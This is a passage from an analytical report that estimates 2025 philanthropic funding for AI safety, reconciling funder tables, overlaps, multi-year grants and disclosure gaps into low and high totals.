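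Manifund later replaced the $350m with $200m, which is only a target from Longview's hiring materials. The $150m reduction is larger than McAleese's total for 2024. Longview's later job posting said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, also makes grants without disclosing whose money it is giving. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists $1.096m for the Center for AI Safety, $726,000 for Palisade Research and $584,000 for MATS Research in 2025. It also lists $562,000 for Longview's American charity, which could be counted in both organisations' totals.

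### Giving by AI company employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company. At its February 2026 valuation of $380bn, their pledges would be worth about $38bn, or eleven times all the funding in Trace. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the money could go to any cause. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match their donations.

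Very little of what employees give can be identified. Manifund's table has no row for employee giving, and the donor lists of MIRI and Epoch AI give names but not employers. For example, Epoch lists $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner in January 2025 but does not mention that he once worked at OpenAI. Gifts through donor-advised funds are even harder to trace.

Matching makes the private share harder to measure. MIRI included employers' matching donations in its fundraiser total without listing them separately. If an employee gives $10,000 and her company matches it, the total rises by $20,000, half of which is company money.

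Other funders' totals may also include gifts from AI company employees. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so its total should contain none. Longview's clients, AISTOF's backers and the anonymous donors to Lightcone Commons could all include employees. If so, adding a separate estimate for employee giving would count some gifts twice, and no published figure shows how much.

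### Working backwards from a recipient's income

Unlisted gifts still reach the recipient's accounts, so a compiler can sometimes estimate them by subtraction:

**residual = total income − grants traceable to a named donor**

If an organisation takes in $5m and its known donors gave $4m, unlisted donors gave at most $1m, provided that both figures cover the same dates and follow the same accounting rules. They may have given much less, because the remaining $1m also includes any fees, investment returns and other earnings.

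Epoch is a good test because it lists every donation of $70,000 or more, but its first tax return as an independent charity can't be used. That return, for 2024, is reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* and reports revenue of only $180,010. Epoch didn't leave its fiscal sponsor until early 2025, so most of its money was still in the sponsor's accounts. Subtracting the $4.21m of listed gifts from that revenue gives a residual of about −$4m.

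Epoch AI's annual reports give more useful totals. The *2024 Impact Report* lists $7m raised from "donors and collaborators", and Epoch AI (2026) gives $10.3m for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $7.0m | $10.3m |
| Listed gifts with an amount | $4.21m | $9.96m |
| **Residual** | **$2.79m** | **$0.35m** |
| Residual as a share of money raised | 40% | 3% |

Epoch's residual of $2.79m for 2024 probably includes fees from OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch released that year. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that unlisted donors gave Epoch $2.79m in 2024 and then almost stopped. The $7m figure is also rounded. Epoch reported that its fundraising grew by 40% in 2025, which implies about $7.4m for 2024 and a residual of about $3.1m.

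The $345,000 residual for 2025 has to cover donations below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences gift whose amount Epoch doesn't list, and fees for 13 commissioned projects and consultations. If it were all fees, it would average about $26,500 per commission, but Epoch has said that its projects typically cost between $100,000 and $1m. One of the 13 was probably the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which involved writing 50 research-level problems. The residual looks too small to cover the fees, let alone any unlisted gifts.

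Timing could explain this. Epoch dates three of its listed gifts, worth $1.2m in total, to January 2025. If its annual reports counted that money in 2024, the residual would fall to $1.59m for 2024 and rise more than fourfold, to $1.55m, for 2025. Combining the two years avoids this problem and gives a residual of about $3.1m out of $17.3m. That is an upper limit on unlisted donations, because it includes the fees from OpenAI and other clients.

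The residual also depends on the cut-off for listing donors. An older version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* listed only donations above $100,000. Applying that threshold to 2025 would leave out two gifts of $70,000 and $85,000, raising the residual from $345,000 to $500,000.

Transfers between related organisations can create a much larger error. The Future of Life Institute reported contributions of $45.2m in 2025, compared with $21.1m in its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. Its total assets at the end of 2025 were $5.7m, although it had received cryptocurrency worth $665m four years earlier. If a related organisation now holds that money and passes some of it back each year, the transfers could look like new donations. A compiler should find out where the $45.2m came from before counting any of it as unlisted giving.

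### Privacy and disclosure

Donors rarely say publicly why they keep their giving private, but some reasons are easy to see. A public record of large gifts attracts requests for money, and some funders already get more of these than they want. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited ones. People with large cryptocurrency holdings may worry about theft or extortion. An AI company employee might not want colleagues to know that she funds the company's critics.

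Recipients may want privacy too. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues noted in a payout report for the Long-Term Future Fund that 52 grantees had asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. Those grants made up $1.41m of the $13.0m recommended. The fund still included them in its total, so a compiler could count the money without knowing who received it.

Funding can create a conflict of interest, which is one argument for disclosing it. In December 2024, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath, which OpenAI was using to demonstrate its new model, o3. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports a contractor's complaint that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch now publishes its large donors, clients and conflicts of interest.

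Secrecy can also lead other donors to misdirect their money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, argues that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has enough money or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. To judge that, donors need to know the amount of a gift more than the name of the giver. MIRI's 2021 announcement gave the size of the gift and the yearly spending limits, so other donors could see how long the money would last without knowing who gave it.

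## A worked total for 2025

The best starting point for a 2025 total is the table of funders in the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. Manifund doesn't add up its 2025 column, so the sum in the last row below is this report's own calculation.

| Funder | 2025 | Grants or projects | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | Its public lists for two funds |
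| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | – | A staff member's post |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 88 | Its 2025 round, all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30m | – | A wiki page |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15m | – | Manifund's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | Its announcement |
| Manifund | $6m | 144 | Its own records |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2m | 20 | EA Funds' database |
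| **Sum** | **$566m** | | |

Three other funders are listed at zero for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing for AI safety that year, and Lightcone Commons didn't exist yet. BlueDot Impact made 17 grants worth $9,516 in total, which Manifund rounds down to zero. Astralis and the GTR AI Safety Fund have a dash, meaning Manifund has no figure for them, but adding up the column counts them as zero.

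Schmidt Sciences' $10m covers the 27 projects it announced in February 2025. Manifund leaves out the later group of 21 projects because two of the universities involved announced their awards in March 2026.

### Scope, overlap and omissions

The largest scope question is whether to include Coefficient's GCR Opportunities Fund, which accounts for $85.0m of the $409m. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the fund supports work that "falls outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds". A compiler relying on that description might exclude all $85.0m.

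The grants suggest otherwise. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten grants from March to June 2025, worth $37.1m in total. Seven of them, worth $35.8m, are for AI safety, judging by their titles and recipients. They include $25.6m for BlueDot, $6.65m for FAR.AI's events and outreach, and $1.69m for a summer fellowship. The other three went to a programme for young people, a fellowship on existential risk at the University of Chicago, and a small research project.

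If all ten are on the fund's list, another 33 grants make up the remaining $47.9m. Some of that money is probably not for AI safety, because the fund also supports the effective altruism movement. For example, Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $602,000 for its 2025 operating expenses, under the heading "capacity building for catastrophic risks". EA Funds ran the LTFF, but this grant paid for running costs, so it doesn't need to be subtracted from the LTFF's $1.2m of grants.

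The next table corrects the $566m one step at a time, once with the GCR Opportunities Fund and once without it.

| Step | Change | With the fund | Without it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Manifund's column | – | $566.2m | $481.2m | |
| SFF's other causes | −$5.0m | $561.2m | $476.2m | About 86% of the round was for AI |
| AISTOF's grants through Manifund | −$1.8m | $559.4m | $474.4m | Both rows include them |
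| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | +$7.1m | $566.5m | $481.5m | No row in the table |
| Founders Pledge | +$2.4m | $568.9m | $483.9m | No row in the table |
| Astralis | +$20.0m | $588.9m | $503.9m | Manifund has no 2025 figure |

The first three corrections almost cancel out, raising the total by only $0.3m. For 2025, Manifund gives an amount for only one transfer between two funders in the table, AISTOF's $1.75m. The overlap from Longview's clients could be much larger, but nobody has published enough to subtract it.

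FLI's 2025 page lists eight grants totalling $7.08m. The largest are $2.3m to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, $1.95m to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI, and $1m to HITRECORD, a media company. A total limited to research would exclude the HITRECORD grant. FLI also runs a programme that pays people who make videos and other media about AI safety. It doesn't publish the sizes of those grants, so its total for the year may be higher.

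Founders Pledge reports that its programme on global catastrophic risks received $10.8m in contributions in 2025 and had 15 grantees. The programme may have granted a different amount that year, and some of the money supports talks between governments on nuclear stability. The table therefore counts only Founders Pledge's known 2025 grants to three AI safety groups: the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research and MATS Research.

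The $20m for Astralis is a yearly average from its first 18 months. It belongs in the table because zero is almost certainly wrong, but the true 2025 amount could easily be $10m higher or lower.

The SFF figure could also be too low. SFF's website shows $41m for 2024, about twice that year's main round, so that total must include other gifts. The $35m for 2025 is almost exactly the size of the main round, so either there were hardly any other gifts that year or the website doesn't include them. In 2024, Jaan Tallinn's gifts through SFF's Initiative Committee included at least $9.8m for AI safety.

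The $589m total is the better estimate, because leaving out the GCR Opportunities Fund would remove at least $35.8m of AI safety money to exclude an unknown amount of funding for other work.

### The same money by year of use

The $589m total mostly counts multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded. A total by year of use would count only the part of each grant meant for 2025, including grants awarded in earlier years.

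The two largest grants to spread are $28.7m for FAR.AI and $25.6m for BlueDot, each over three years. Both are very likely in the $409m. Longterm Wiki's copy of the FAR.AI entry is labelled "Navigating Transformative AI", the name of Coefficient's main AI fund. Good Ventures files the BlueDot grant under capacity building for catastrophic risks, and the head of that programme is on the GCR Opportunities Fund's team. The fund's 2025 total fell by $12.0m in late September 2026, but removing the BlueDot grant would explain that fall only if Coefficient had added about $13.6m of other grants at the same time.

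Several other grants, each covering two years, also need to be spread across those years. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists $11.5m for a think tank, and its *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists $4.1m. Among the earlier grants, Longterm Wiki (2026) lists $1.8m for FAR.AI's events and outreach, and *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists $2.47m.

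The table below spreads each grant evenly by month, starting in the month of the award. The think tank's entry gives no month, so its grant is assumed to start in July.

| Grant | Term | Full amount | Part for 2025 | Change to the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research, September 2025 | 3 years | $28.68m | $3.19m | −$25.49m |
| BlueDot, June 2025 | 3 years | $25.65m | $4.99m | −$20.66m |
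| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025 | 2 years | $11.51m | $2.88m | −$8.63m |
| FAR.AI, events, April 2025 | 2 years | $6.65m | $2.49m | −$4.16m |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 2 years | $4.13m | $1.89m | −$2.24m |
| BlueDot, August 2024 | 2 years | $2.47m | $1.23m | +$1.23m |
| FAR.AI, events, April 2024 | 2 years | $1.80m | $0.90m | +$0.90m |
| FAR.AI, general support, April 2024 | 3 years | $2.16m | $0.72m | +$0.72m |
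| **Net change** | | | | **−$58.3m** |

This lowers the total from $589m to $531m. The two three-year grants account for $46.2m of the reduction. Counting a full third of each in 2025, regardless of the month it was awarded, would move only $36.2m out of the year.

The earlier grants add back $2.9m because Coefficient gave these organisations much less in 2024. By its own figures, Coefficient's total AI giving grew more slowly, from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025. If every grant were split equally between the year of the award and the year after, the amount for use in 2025 would be half of each year's total, or $259.5m, which is 74% of the 2025 commitments.

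Applying the same 74% to Coefficient's $409m would reduce it by about $107m and lower the field's total to $482m. The real adjustment could be smaller, since some grants last only a year, or larger, since others last three. Nobody has published the terms of enough grants to determine its size. Most of the other funders' terms are unknown too, so both totals count those funders' money in the year it was awarded.

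The scope and timing corrections can also overlap. A compiler who leaves out the GCR Opportunities Fund has already removed the whole BlueDot grant. Subtracting another $20.66m to spread the grant over three years would make the total too low.

### A low and a high total

A low total counts only money that a grant list or a funder's own figure ties to AI safety. A high total uses more generous figures and allows for grants that Coefficient hasn't listed. Both count grants in the year they were awarded.

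| Funder | Low | High | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, main AI fund | $324.3m | $324.3m | The public list |
| Coefficient, GCR Opportunities Fund | $35.8m | $85.0m | The seven AI grants, or the whole list |
| Coefficient, unlisted grants | – | $102.3m | None, or a fifth of its AI giving |
| Longview | $11.1m | $60.0m | Its Frontier AI Fund only, or the figure in the staff member's post |
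| SFF, Schmidt Sciences, FLI and LTFF | $48.3m | $48.3m | As corrected above |
| Macroscopic | – | $30.0m | Nothing, or all its grants |
| Astralis | – | $20.0m | Nothing, or its average |
| AISTOF and Manifund | $6.0m | $19.2m | Manifund's platform only, or both without the overlap |
| Founders Pledge | $2.4m | $10.8m | Three known grants, or all contributions |
| **Total** | **$428m** | **$700m** | |

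The low total is certainly too low, because it counts nothing from Macroscopic or Astralis. The high total would be right only if several generous assumptions were all true. For example, it includes Macroscopic's grants for other causes and assumes that none of Longview's clients appear in another row.

The allowance for unlisted grants has the largest effect. It assumes that Coefficient's lists leave out every grant from donors other than Good Ventures, and that those donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient's AI giving. The $409.3m would then be four fifths of the full amount, which would be $511.6m.

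There is some evidence that the lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving reported $157m for technical AI safety in 2025, in more than 200 grants, but the main AI fund's list has only 189 entries for all kinds of AI work. Some entries combine several grants, so this doesn't show how much money is missing. There is also reason to doubt that as much as $102m is missing, because if Coefficient's AI giving was $511.6m, about $161m must have gone to policy and other work outside the $351m. The listed grants alone would leave $58m for that work.

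Ranked by size, the possible corrections are:

| Correction | Largest effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add Coefficient's unlisted grants | +$102m | Guess |
| Leave out the GCR Opportunities Fund | −$85m | Measured amount, but much of it is for AI |
| Spread eight multi-year grants | −$58m | Calculated from published terms, with one assumed date |
| Count only Longview's Frontier AI Fund | −$49m | Guess that the rest shouldn't count |
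| Leave out Macroscopic | −$30m | Guess that none of it was for AI |
| Add Astralis | +$20m | Guess based on an average |
| Count AISTOF only through Manifund | −$15m | Guess that it gave nothing elsewhere |
| Add Founders Pledge | +$11m | Measured contributions, unknown AI share |
| Add FLI | +$7m | Measured |
| Remove SFF's other causes | −$5m | Measured round, estimated AI share |
| Remove AISTOF's overlap with Manifund | −$2m | Measured |

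Better records from Coefficient and Longview would therefore improve the total far more than further work on the smaller funders. Correcting the AISTOF overlap matters least, although it is the easiest error to prove.

### Other figures for 2025

No other compiler seems to have published a total for philanthropic AI safety funding in 2025. McAleese's survey stops at 2024. Manifund's Trace database is cumulative and draws on many of the same lists, so filtering it by year wouldn't provide an independent check.

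Coefficient's $351m is the closest published figure, but it covers only one funder. Using it in place of the $409m would lower the field's total from $589m to $531m. Spreading the eight grants would, by coincidence, give the same total, and doing both would lower it to $473m.

*Historical EA funding data* also includes 2025, but it covers effective altruism as a whole. One commenter thought the 2025 data was too noisy to form an opinion from, because the results depended on whether each funder published its grants early or late in the year.

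The best independent comparison for this total is estimated spending. The earlier estimate, based on about 860 staff, was $258m a year using McAleese's rule of thumb and $426m using Redwood Research's high ratio of expenses to wages. Both are below the $482m estimate for money meant for use in 2025. Organisations may have saved some of the money they received, and some funding goes to students, independent researchers and events, which a staff count leaves out.
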